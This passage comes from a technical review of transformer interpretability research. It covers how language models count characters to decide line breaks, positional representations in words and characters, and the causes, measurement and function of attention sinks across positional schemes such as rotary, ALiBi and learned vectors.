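3. **Comparing the two.** "Boundary" heads attend from the current token to the last line break when the count is slightly below the width. One such head can't distinguish 5 remaining characters from 17, but several heads with different offsets can do so together.
4. **Deciding.** Late in the model, the number of characters remaining and the length of the next word lie in nearly orthogonal directions, so one flat boundary separates "fits" from "doesn't fit". On real text this boundary scored 0.91, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

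The third step works like the sinusoidal previous-token head, but with characters in place of tokens. Instead of rotating each position vector onto the next one, W_QK rotates the vector for a count of 45, for example, onto the vector for a width of about 50. In the residual stream, the directions for a count and a width have a cosine similarity of at most 0.25. After W_Q and W_K are applied, the similarity is close to 1 for pairs with this offset. A straight-line representation wouldn't allow this, because the score would be the product of count and width, which keeps rising and has no peak where the two nearly match.

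The analysis applies W_Q and W_K to the probe directions without any rotation for distance, as if the head had the same QK matrix at every distance. If Haiku's unpublished positional scheme is rotary, the good match between predicted and observed attention would suggest that the boundary heads use planes that rotate very little over the length of a line.

### Testing whether the model uses the count

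Gurnee and colleagues deleted the directions that encode the count at one early layer, and the loss rose sharply only where the next token was a line break. Deleting random directions had no comparable effect. Deletion can give misleading results if other features share the same directions, but the researchers consider this less likely here because the count is active on nearly every token.

They also edited the count directly by subtracting the average vector for 42 characters at the end of the "aluminum" prompt and adding the average for another count, in three early layers. This changed whether the model broke the line, even when they edited only the six main directions. The average vector for a count also contains anything that usually accompanies that count, such as the number of tokens in the line, so the edit alone doesn't prove that the model counts characters. The correction for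 token length in the counting heads is better evidence that it does.

Ordinary text could also mislead the model. In code diffs, the string "@@" marks a place where a new count should start. Inserting it into the "aluminum" prompt drew the counting heads' attention away from the line break and disrupted the prediction. Of 180 two-character strings tested, most had a moderate effect and a few, mainly from code, had a large one. Strings that drew more attention away from the line break also tended to disrupt the prediction more.

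Their first attempt, which used only probes and interventions, had failed. They tested for a blend of token position and line width that the model doesn't represent cleanly, and didn't expect the width to appear only on line-break tokens. The dictionary helped them find the right quantities, but they understood the features only after testing them on artificially wrapped text.

### The same count in open models

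T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) repeated the probing on models with public weights, using 1,000 web documents wrapped at 150 characters. The accuracy column gives the share of line breaks the model predicted correctly.

| Model | Layer with the best probe | R² for the character count | Accuracy on line breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 6 | 0.36 | 12–20% (four sizes) |
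| Pythia-160m | 3 | 0.74 | 36% |
| Pythia-410m | 6 | 0.72 | 64% |
| Qwen3 8B | 5 | 0.85 | 63% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 11 | 0.87 | 78% |

All the models except GPT-2 use rotary embeddings. The two Pythia models show why a successful probe doesn't establish that a model uses the information the probe finds. The count is about equally easy to read from both, but the larger model predicts nearly twice as many line breaks. The smaller model may fail to use its count, or it may fail at a later step, such as comparing the count with the width. We can't tell which from the probe.

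A low probe score doesn't mean the model isn't using position information. Gemma 3 models predicted 64% to 75% of line breaks, although the best probe R² in the 4-billion-parameter version was 0.49. In Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and Gemma 2 9B, the average vectors go around a circle about once over the length of a line. A linear probe that read only that circle would reach an R² of about 0.61 at best.

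Public dictionaries for Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B also contain bump-shaped features for the character count. One Llama feature peaks at about 62 characters and one Gemma feature at about 69. The peaks of the 20 most position-sensitive features cover almost the whole line. In both models, the directions of the selected features reproduce most of the curve. Automatic labels, which describe a feature from the texts that activate it, often omit this role.

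Because every line in the experiment had the same width, a feature for "62 characters so far" is also a feature for "88 characters left". Haiku represents the two counts separately, but we can't tell from T-Tech's data whether the open models do. Wrapping the same documents at several widths would distinguish the two counts. T-Tech also ran no interventions, so the open-model features are good candidates for what those models use, but nobody has confirmed this as Gurnee and colleagues did for Haiku.

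### Positions counted in words

Words are another natural unit of position, because a head that needs the previous word can't find it at a fixed token offset when words range from one token to three or more. Nanda, in *Tiny Mech Interp Projects*, calls representations of position in such units emergent positional embeddings. The idea came from a GPT-2 circuit that identifies which of two people in a sentence receives something. Its heads pass along whether the right name came first or second, and researchers can swap that information between sentences where the names are at different token positions.

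Nanda gave GPT-2 small a fixed opening of 19 tokens followed by seven random words of one to three tokens each. A probe on the residual stream after layer 3 then used each word's final token to predict the word's place in the sequence, from first to seventh. Among tokens at the same absolute position, the probe's predictions still strongly favored the correct place, so it wasn't relying only on absolute position. It worked best on the early words and was much less reliable on later ones.

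He suggests that a head might attend to an anchor, such as a full stop, with a score of 3 and to each token that starts a word with a score of 1. After n words, the words' share of the attention is n/(e² + n). That share is 0.12 after one word, 0.21 after two and 0.29 after three, but it rises by only about 0.04 between the sixth and the seventh. The probe's results fit this pattern. If he is right, models track "third word in this sentence" rather than "98th word in the text". Haiku's counting heads use line breaks as anchors in a similar way.

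This is much weaker evidence than the character-count study. Nanda recorded no accuracy figure, and he didn't balance the absolute positions across the seven words, so the probe could still use them. It could also detect whether a token begins with a space, as all one-token words in his prompts do. He didn't test whether any head reads the directions that the probe found. One test would be to remove those directions and check whether attention changes in heads that attend to the previous word.

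### Keeping position out of the dictionary

Dictionaries could mix position with content, for example by learning one feature for commas early in a text and another for commas later on. We can check by measuring how much of each feature's variation is explained by position. Values near 0% or 100% for every feature would mean the dictionary keeps position and content apart. Even then, some researchers would prefer to handle position separately, since a single curve is easier to understand than dozens of features that each cover a range of positions.

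Removing position before training a dictionary is easy at the input of GPT-2, where we can subtract the known position vector. In later layers, we could subtract the average at each position, as Song and Zhong do. This average accounts for most of GPT-2's strongest direction of variation up to about layer 8, so a dictionary trained on what remains would not need features for it. But the dictionary would still have to represent position that depends on the text, such as word and character counts.

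In Shortformer and rotary models, the input to the residual stream contains no position information, but later layers do, so separating it out can still be useful. In Llama 2, the position part is small but not zero. Subtracting the average is as easy there as in GPT-2, but less useful.

Another proposal is to run the model twice on the same text, shifting the position numbers by a different random amount in each run, and to keep only what the two runs have in common. In GPT-2, this would remove information specific to the learned position vectors. A count that comes from the causal mask would survive, because a shift doesn't change how many tokens each position can attend to. In a rotary model, both runs are identical, so the method would remove nothing.

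## Attention sinks and the positional scheme

In most large language models, the first token of the text is an attention sink for many heads, whatever that token is. Sinks make it harder to sort attention into content matches and distance preferences. The first token is one place back from the second and 999 places back from the thousandth, so no single offset describes the preference, and the preference usually doesn't depend on the word at the query.

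Sink tokens also tend to have massive activations, a few extremely large entries in their residual-stream vectors. The long BOS vector that Ruscio and colleagues found in Llama-3.2-3B has a length of only 1.1 before the first layer and 20 after it, and the massive values appear within the next few layers. However, *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (Gu, Pang and colleagues, 2024) found that the first token's keys and values are unusually short in Llama 3 8B and several other models. Normalization rescales the vector before W_K and W_V act on it, so its unusual direction affects the keys and values but its length doesn't. The first token's key scores highly because it points in nearly the same direction as most queries. Since its value is short, a head that attends to the sink writes very little.

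### Measuring sinks

Gu and colleagues introduced the metric that several later papers use:

1. For each head, take the attention weights that all queries from position k onwards give to the token at position k, and average them. The result is α_k.
2. Count the head as having a sink at position k if α_k is above a threshold ε.
3. Sink_k is the share of all the model's heads that pass.

The Sink₁ measurement uses a threshold of ε = 0.3 and texts of 64 tokens. A head that spread its attention evenly would have an average weight on the first token (α₁) of 0.074, so the threshold is about four times that. Llama 2 7B has a Sink₁ of 92%. Because α₁ tends to fall as a text gets longer, values from texts of different lengths are not directly comparable.

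A sink can hide what else a head does. The one-plane previous-token head gave 66% of its attention to the previous token in "the dog chased the cat". If we put BOS in front and a slow plane gives it a score of 5, BOS gets 83% of the attention and the previous token gets 11%. An analyst who averaged these weights would probably call it a sink head. But the previous token still gets about four times as much attention as either of its neighbours, as before, because the softmax denominator cancels in that ratio. Leaving out BOS and rescaling the remaining weights recovers the original pattern.

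The sink's score also works as a threshold, because the head attends elsewhere only when another token scores about as high. In the Gemma 7B head that attends to an apostrophe one token back and otherwise to BOS, the apostrophe has to outscore BOS. Explaining when such a head is active therefore requires accounting for the sink's score as well as the match itself. In rotary models, that score can come from the slow planes that Jonasson calls rotary offset features, which align the keys of sink tokens with the average query.

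### Does the first token's rotation cause the sink?

In *What are you sinking?*, Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri (2025) argue that the positional scheme determines the kind of sink a model develops. They see sinks as reference points that keep the model's vectors comparable, and sort models into three groups.

| Pattern | Models | Scheme |
|---|---|---|
| One sink at BOS, with 30–40% of attention | Llama 3.1 and 3.2, Mistral, Gemma | Standard rotary |
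| Several sinks with 10–15% each | Qwen 2.5, Phi-2 | Rotary with slower rotation |
| First token in early layers, last token in later ones | BERT, XLM-RoBERTa | Learned position vectors |

They attribute the first group to implementations numbering positions from 0, which leaves the first token's key unrotated. They claim that this gives the key an advantage over other keys, and that slower rotation reduces the advantage.

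The first part of this can't be right, because position 0 is an arbitrary label in a rotary model, and starting the numbering at a different value changes none of the attention scores.

The grouping is also weak evidence that the positional scheme is responsible. BERT has no causal mask and places special tokens at both ends of its input, and either could explain its two sinks. Llama 3.1's rotary base of 500,000 is much closer to Qwen 2.5's 1,000,000 than to Gemma 7B's 10,000, yet Llama and Gemma share a group. The definition of a sink is also lenient. A token qualifies if enough queries (30% to 50%) give it a weight above the 90th percentile, and a tenth of weights exceed that level however small they are. In their 2026 paper, the same researchers report a Qwen-2.5-3B head that gives nearly all its attention to the first token.

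To test the rotation's role in attention sinks, Kiya, Ohashi and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks*, gave the first token's key the rotation of a randomly chosen later position and left everything else unchanged. On 64-token Wikipedia texts without BOS, Sink₁ stayed at 0.93 in Llama-2-7B and went from 0.92 to 0.91 in Llama-3.2-3B, from 0.82 to 0.79 in Qwen2-7B and from 0.73 to 0.75 in Pythia-1B. In Mistral-7B it rose from 0.03 to 0.15.

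This is good evidence against a special role for the unrotated key, but the texts were short. In the slower half of Llama 2's planes, a shift of 63 positions turns a key by at most 0.63 radians. If the sink's score comes mainly from slow planes, as in Gemma's apostrophe head, the intervention hardly changes that score. The result therefore doesn't show that a sink would survive a shift of several thousand positions. Kiya and colleagues also note that they changed only the key's rotation.

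### Small models with each scheme

A cleaner test of the scheme's influence is to train the same model with different schemes. Gu and colleagues did this with models of about 60 million parameters, trained on 5 billion tokens from the Pile.

| Scheme | Heads with a sink at the first token | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20.4% | 3.81 |
| Sinusoidal vectors | 32.7% | 3.74 |
| Learned vectors | 33.1% | 3.79 |
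| T5-style bias | 35.5% | 5.45 |
| ALiBi | 20.8% | 3.71 |
| Rotary | 18.2% | 3.73 |

Every model developed sinks, including the one with no positional encoding, so sinks don't require a positional scheme, and none of these schemes prevents them. The differences between the rows are harder to interpret. The T5-style model trained badly, so its high figure doesn't mean much. The models with position vectors in the input have more sink heads than the rotary model, but doubling the learning rate raised the rotary model's figure from 18% to 32%.

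The ALiBi figure probably depends on the length of the test texts. Sink heads, like long-range induction heads, need a flat slope, but even the flattest slope subtracts almost 8 points from the first token's score at a distance of 2,000 tokens. We therefore expect fewer sinks in longer texts.

### Repeated tokens

The positional scheme makes a clear difference when a text consists of one repeated token. Gu and colleagues compared Sink₁ on ordinary text, random tokens and repeated tokens.

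| Model | Scheme | Ordinary text | Random tokens | One token repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | Learned vectors | 77.0% | 70.3% | 62.3% |
| Mistral 7B | Rotary | 97.5% | 75.2% | 0% |
| Llama 2 7B | Rotary | 92.5% | 90.1% | 0% |
| Llama 3 8B | Rotary | 99.0% | 91.2% | 0% |

In a rotary or ALiBi model, all copies of the token have the same residual-stream vector in every layer, for the reason given in the discussion of counting with the causal mask. They all have massive activations, so the first copy no longer stands out. Any difference between their scores comes only from the offset. With ALiBi, the score falls with distance, so the first token gets less attention than any other.

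For rotary models, Gu and colleagues prove an upper limit on the attention that any one token can get from the t-th query:

e^(2ξ) / (e^(2ξ) + t − 1)

where ξ is the product of the query's and key's lengths. The limit falls towards zero as the text gets longer, but sometimes only at impractical lengths. With ξ = 1, it is 0.10 at 64 tokens. With ξ = 10, e^(2ξ) is about 485 million, and the limit is close to 1 for any real text. The measured zeros in the table are therefore stronger evidence than the proof.

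Fu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Needs to Focus*, saw the same split when they compared attention patterns. When given repeated tokens, GPT-2 kept its sink, while Llama 2 and the ALiBi model BLOOM lost theirs. Even on ordinary text, Transformer-XL, an older model with relative positions, had its sinks on punctuation and other special tokens rather than at the first token. Fu and colleagues attribute this to its training on text in blocks.

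GPT-2 can identify the first token from its position vector, whereas a rotary or ALiBi model has to identify it by how its vector differs from those of other tokens.

### How GPT-2 builds its sink

Gu and colleagues confirmed the role of the position vector in GPT-2 XL. On repeated tokens, they replaced the first position vector with the fifth, and the share of heads with a sink at the first token fell from 62% to 0.2%. When they swapped the two vectors instead, the fifth token became a sink in 58% of heads.

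Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026), in *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, traced the rest of the circuit in the 124-million-parameter GPT-2. Each GPT-2 head adds a constant vector b, the query bias, to every query. The score then has an extra term:

score(i, j) = (W_Q xᵢ + b)ᵀ W_K xⱼ = xᵢᵀ W_QK xⱼ + bᵀ W_K xⱼ

(The head also adds a constant to every key, but the resulting term is the same for all of a query's keys and cancels in the softmax.) The last term raises or lowers a key's score by the same amount for every query, which is what a sink requires. Ran-Milo and colleagues found that in most of the deeper layers this term is much larger for the first token than for any other.

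It is large because the first MLP turns the first position vector into a vector with very large values in a few coordinates. In almost every later layer, bᵀW_K gives the most weight to those same coordinates.

To check each step, Ran-Milo and colleagues changed parts of the model and measured the average attention from tokens in the second half of 40-token texts to the first token. With uniform attention, this average would be about 0.03.

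| Change | Attention to the first token |
|---|---|
| None | 0.563 |
| Set the first token's embedding to zero, keep its position vector | 0.561 |
| Replace the first position vector with the second | 0.017 |
| Swap the MLP-processed position signals of tokens 1 and 2 | 0.035 |
| Swap only the unprocessed position vectors after the first MLP | 0.557 |
| Skip all MLPs | 0.283 |
| Set the query bias to zero | 0.251 |
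| Set to zero the key weights for the three largest coordinates | 0.367 |
| Set to zero the key weights for three random coordinates | 0.563 |

The two swaps show that later layers use the processed signal, not the original vector. This is consistent with the GPT-2 XL result, because Gu and colleagues swapped the vectors before the first layer, and the MLP then processed them at their new positions.

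The circuit is probably incomplete. Without the query bias, the first token still gets about seven times as much attention as under uniform attention, so part of the sink must come from the ordinary query-key match. The experiment also covers only short texts in one small model. Even so, this is one of the more complete accounts of a sink, and an analyst can check most of it from the weights alone by computing bᵀW_K and the MLP's response to the first position vector.

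Llama models have sinks but no position vectors and no query bias, so they can't use this circuit. Ran-Milo and colleagues conclude that different architectures produce sinks in different ways, and that a fix for one architecture may not work for another. This and the small-model experiments suggest that the positional scheme affects how a model produces a sink much more than whether it has one.

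### Tokens that attend only to themselves

In a rotary model, the first token differs from the others because the causal mask lets it attend only to itself. To test whether this causes the sink, Kiya and colleagues forced the token at position 16 to attend only to itself in every layer. The texts again had 64 tokens and no BOS.

| Model | Sink at position 16 before | Sink at position 16 after |
|---|---|---|
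| Llama-2-7B | 0.007 | 0.84 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.001 | 0.74 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.000 | 0.51 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.000 | 0.47 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.037 | 0.15 |

Massive activations also appeared at position 16. The original sink at the first token stayed nearly as strong in most of the models. Forcing self-attention only in layers 1 to 3 produced at least 90% of the full effect, while forcing it only in middle or late layers had almost no effect.

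Rotary scores depend only on the offset between tokens, so the forced token has the same vector in every layer as it would at the start of a text. The experiment in effect places a copy of a first-token vector at position 16, and the heads attend to it there. This suggests that the sink in these models is a kind of content match, in which the mask gives the first token an unusual vector and later heads match that vector at whatever offset it occurs.

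Kiya and colleagues think the important property is that the attention output isn't a blend. They call this value-non-mixing. At most positions, a head averages the values of several different tokens, but the first token's output contains only its own value. Repeated tokens separate this from self-attention, because averaging identical values also gives an unmixed result, however the attention is spread. They generated texts from randomly chosen tokens and put one different token near the start:

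- **No different token.** Nothing is mixed anywhere. In Llama-3.2-3B, every position has massive activations and no position is a sink.
- **A different first token.** Only the first position is unmixed, since every later one also takes in the different token's value. Sink₁ is 0.77 in Llama-3.2-3B.
- **A different token in third place.** The first two positions are unmixed and share the attention. Sink₁ falls to 0.69.

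Llama-2-7B and Qwen2-7B follow the same pattern. The effect is weak in Mistral, with Sink₁ at 0.07 to 0.16, and close to zero in Pythia (at most 0.006). The Pythia result is odd because forced self-attention worked well there. Kiya and colleagues say that the result depends on the input in Mistral and Pythia, but they do not identify the cause. They suggest that some pairs of tokens may have such similar values that mixing them changes little.

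A token can become a sink even if it mixes in values from other tokens. Gu and colleagues trained a model in which the first five tokens form a prefix and can all attend to each other. A sink still formed on one of the prefix tokens, though not always the first. In another experiment, every training text began with two random tokens, and the sink moved to the second one, which does mix values. Their sliding-window models, however, fit the non-mixing explanation. Late in a text, the earliest token still inside the window did not become a sink, so being the earliest visible key isn't enough. We would expect this if a token has to be unmixed when the model computes its vector.

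### BOS or the first position?

In many models, BOS always occupies the first position. Kiya and colleagues separated the two by swapping BOS with the token at position 16.

| Model | First position, BOS there | First position, after the swap | Position 16, after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.76 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.43 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.98 | 0.17 | 0.64 |

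When BOS is moved from the first position, both Llama models have two sinks, one at BOS and one at the first position. In Mistral, the sink mostly follows BOS. This affects the swap test of Urrutia and Salas, which classifies a head as positional or content-based by moving tokens. If the swap moves BOS, a Mistral sink head will look content-based, while a Llama sink head will give a mixed result. If the swap leaves BOS in place, both will look positional.

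Ruscio and colleagues also moved BOS to the ninth position and got similar results. In Llama-3.2-1B, the new position had a sink magnitude of 0.92 and the first position kept 0.59. In Mistral, the new position had 0.94. But when they replaced BOS with a random uncommon token, the sink at the first position disappeared. They conclude that sinks are anchored to a token and not to a position. Kiya and colleagues, however, found a strong sink without BOS in a closely related model.

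| | Ruscio and colleagues | Kiya and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.2-3B |
| First token | Random uncommon token | Ordinary first token of a Wikipedia text |
| Text length | 256 | 64 |
| Measure | Highest average weight of any head in a layer | Share of all heads averaging above 0.3 |
| Result | Below 0.05 | 0.92 |

The difference in measures can't explain the gap. The highest value in a layer must be at least as large as a typical head's, so Ruscio and colleagues' measure should produce the larger number. A value below 0.05 means that no head in the layer gave the first token much more than the 0.024 it would get under uniform attention. Text length is also an unlikely cause. In the forced self-attention test on Llama-3.2-3B, lengthening the texts from 64 to 256 tokens reduced the sink only from 0.74 to 0.67.

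Whether the tokens are random does not seem to matter for attention sinks either. Llama-3.2-3B still had a Sink₁ of 0.77 on Kiya and colleagues' repeated-token texts, whose first tokens were chosen at random. Gu and colleagues found that about 90% of heads in Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B kept a sink when the whole text was random.

Two explanations remain. The 1-billion-parameter model may behave differently from the larger ones, or the measurement may come from a layer where sinks are weak. The second seems more likely. After BOS was moved, the first position in the 1-billion-parameter model held an ordinary token and still had a magnitude of 0.59. The Mistral figures are also suspiciously low. With BOS in its usual place, Ruscio and colleagues report 0.27 as the highest average for any head, while Kiya and colleagues find that 98% of Mistral's heads average above 0.3. Mistral has 32 layers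 of 32 heads, so the 2% that fall short (about 17 heads) are too few to fill a layer, and every layer should have some heads above 0.3. Measuring Llama-3.2-1B in every layer, with and without BOS, would show which explanation is right.

The two groups agree that Mistral's sink depends heavily on BOS. Kiya and colleagues measured a Sink₁ of 0.03 without BOS, which is hard to reconcile with the 75% that Gu and colleagues found for Mistral on random tokens. However, the two groups used different releases of the model and may have treated BOS differently.

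Training data also affects where the sink forms. When Gu and colleagues put a fixed token in second or third place in every training text, about 70% of heads developed a sink there and none did at the first token. Fu and colleagues found that a fixed token near the start became the sink, but when it was placed at about the 16th position or later, the sink formed at the first token instead. One plausible reason is that a sink has to be visible to nearly every query, and the earliest tokens can't attend to a later one. The sink seems to form during training on an early token that the model can reliably recognize. BOS and the first position both qualify, so different models can rely on them to different degrees.

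### What sinks are for

Gu and colleagues trace sinks to the softmax, which makes attention weights sum to 1. A head with nothing useful to attend to must still put its attention somewhere, and attending to a token with a small value vector changes its output least. To test this, they gave each head an extra learned key whose value vector was zero. The extra key became a sink in 73% of heads, the sink at the first token disappeared, and validation loss barely changed. In a model with 1 billion parameters, replacing the softmax with a sigmoid, whose weights need not sum to 1, cut the share of sink heads from 45% to about 2% and raised the loss from 3.07 to 3.10.

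OpenAI's gpt-oss models have a similar learned bias in the softmax. Fu and colleagues report that these models still have a first-token sink, even on repeated tokens. The bias can explain why repeated tokens don't all get the same vector. If the bias gets the same score as each real key, it takes half of the first token's attention but only one eleventh of the tenth token's, so each copy receives a different amount of its own value. It is less clear why gpt-oss has a first-token sink, since the extra key replaced that sink in the small models.

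Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, argue that sinks prevent over-mixing. Each attention layer blends information from different tokens, and after many layers their vectors could become too similar to tell apart. Attending to a sink leaves a token's vector almost unchanged. In their experiments, the sinks depended on context length, depth and how documents were packed together in the training data. If preventing over-mixing were the main reason for sinks, ALiBi models might need fewer of them because their steep heads can't mix distant tokens. In the small-model comparison, however, models with ALiBi and models with no positional encoding had nearly the same share of sink heads.

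Besides attending to a sink, a head could avoid mixing by attending from each token to itself, which puts the attention weights on the diagonal of the pattern. *Sink vs. diagonal patterns as mechanisms for attention switch and oversmoothing prevention* (Súkeník, Lampert and colleagues, 2026) compares the two. It distinguishes a hard switch, where the head writes nothing for some tokens, from a soft switch, where it may write something computed from the token alone. It proves that, under mild conditions, a head is a hard switch exactly when it is a sink. A diagonal head is a soft switch and acts like a small MLP.

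They also examined whether mixing makes tokens more alike, since a head's OV circuit could in principle counteract the mixing. In most heads of the four models they measured, token vectors became more similar as attention became more uniform, which supports the premise of the over-mixing argument.

Súkeník and colleagues prove that, over a wide range of settings, a sink requires smaller weights than a diagonal pattern, which would explain why sinks are more common in trained models. If the sink's vector z₀ points away from all the others, the matrix W_QK = −c z₀z₀ᵀ, with c > 0, is enough to build a sink. Suppose all vectors have length 1, every other token has a cosine similarity of −0.3 with z₀, and c is 20. Each non-sink query then has a score of 20 × 0.3 = 6 with the sink and −20 × 0.09 = −1.8 with every other key. In a text of 64 tokens, the sink gets about 97% of the attention from each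 of these queries.

The required geometry occurs in real models. In the middle layers of GPT-2 small, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 7B, Súkeník and colleagues found that the BOS vector had a negative similarity with every other token in their samples. GPT-2 small uses learned position vectors and the other two use rotary embeddings, so this geometry arises under both schemes. In a rotary model, the match between the query and the BOS key must also hold after rotation at every offset, which favours planes that rotate slowly or not at all.

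A diagonal pattern needs much more from W_QK than a sink does, because each token has to match itself better than it matches any other. Position can help. A rotary head can use fast planes to favour Δ = 0, and the self-attending heads in Gemma 7B may do this, acting as soft switches that pass on a token's own information without mixing in information from other tokens. ALiBi's bias already favours Δ = 0 in every head, most strongly in those with steep slopes. If heads tend to learn whichever pattern needs less from W_QK, steep ALiBi heads should rely more on diagonals and flat ones more on sinks. Researchers could check this in BLOOM.
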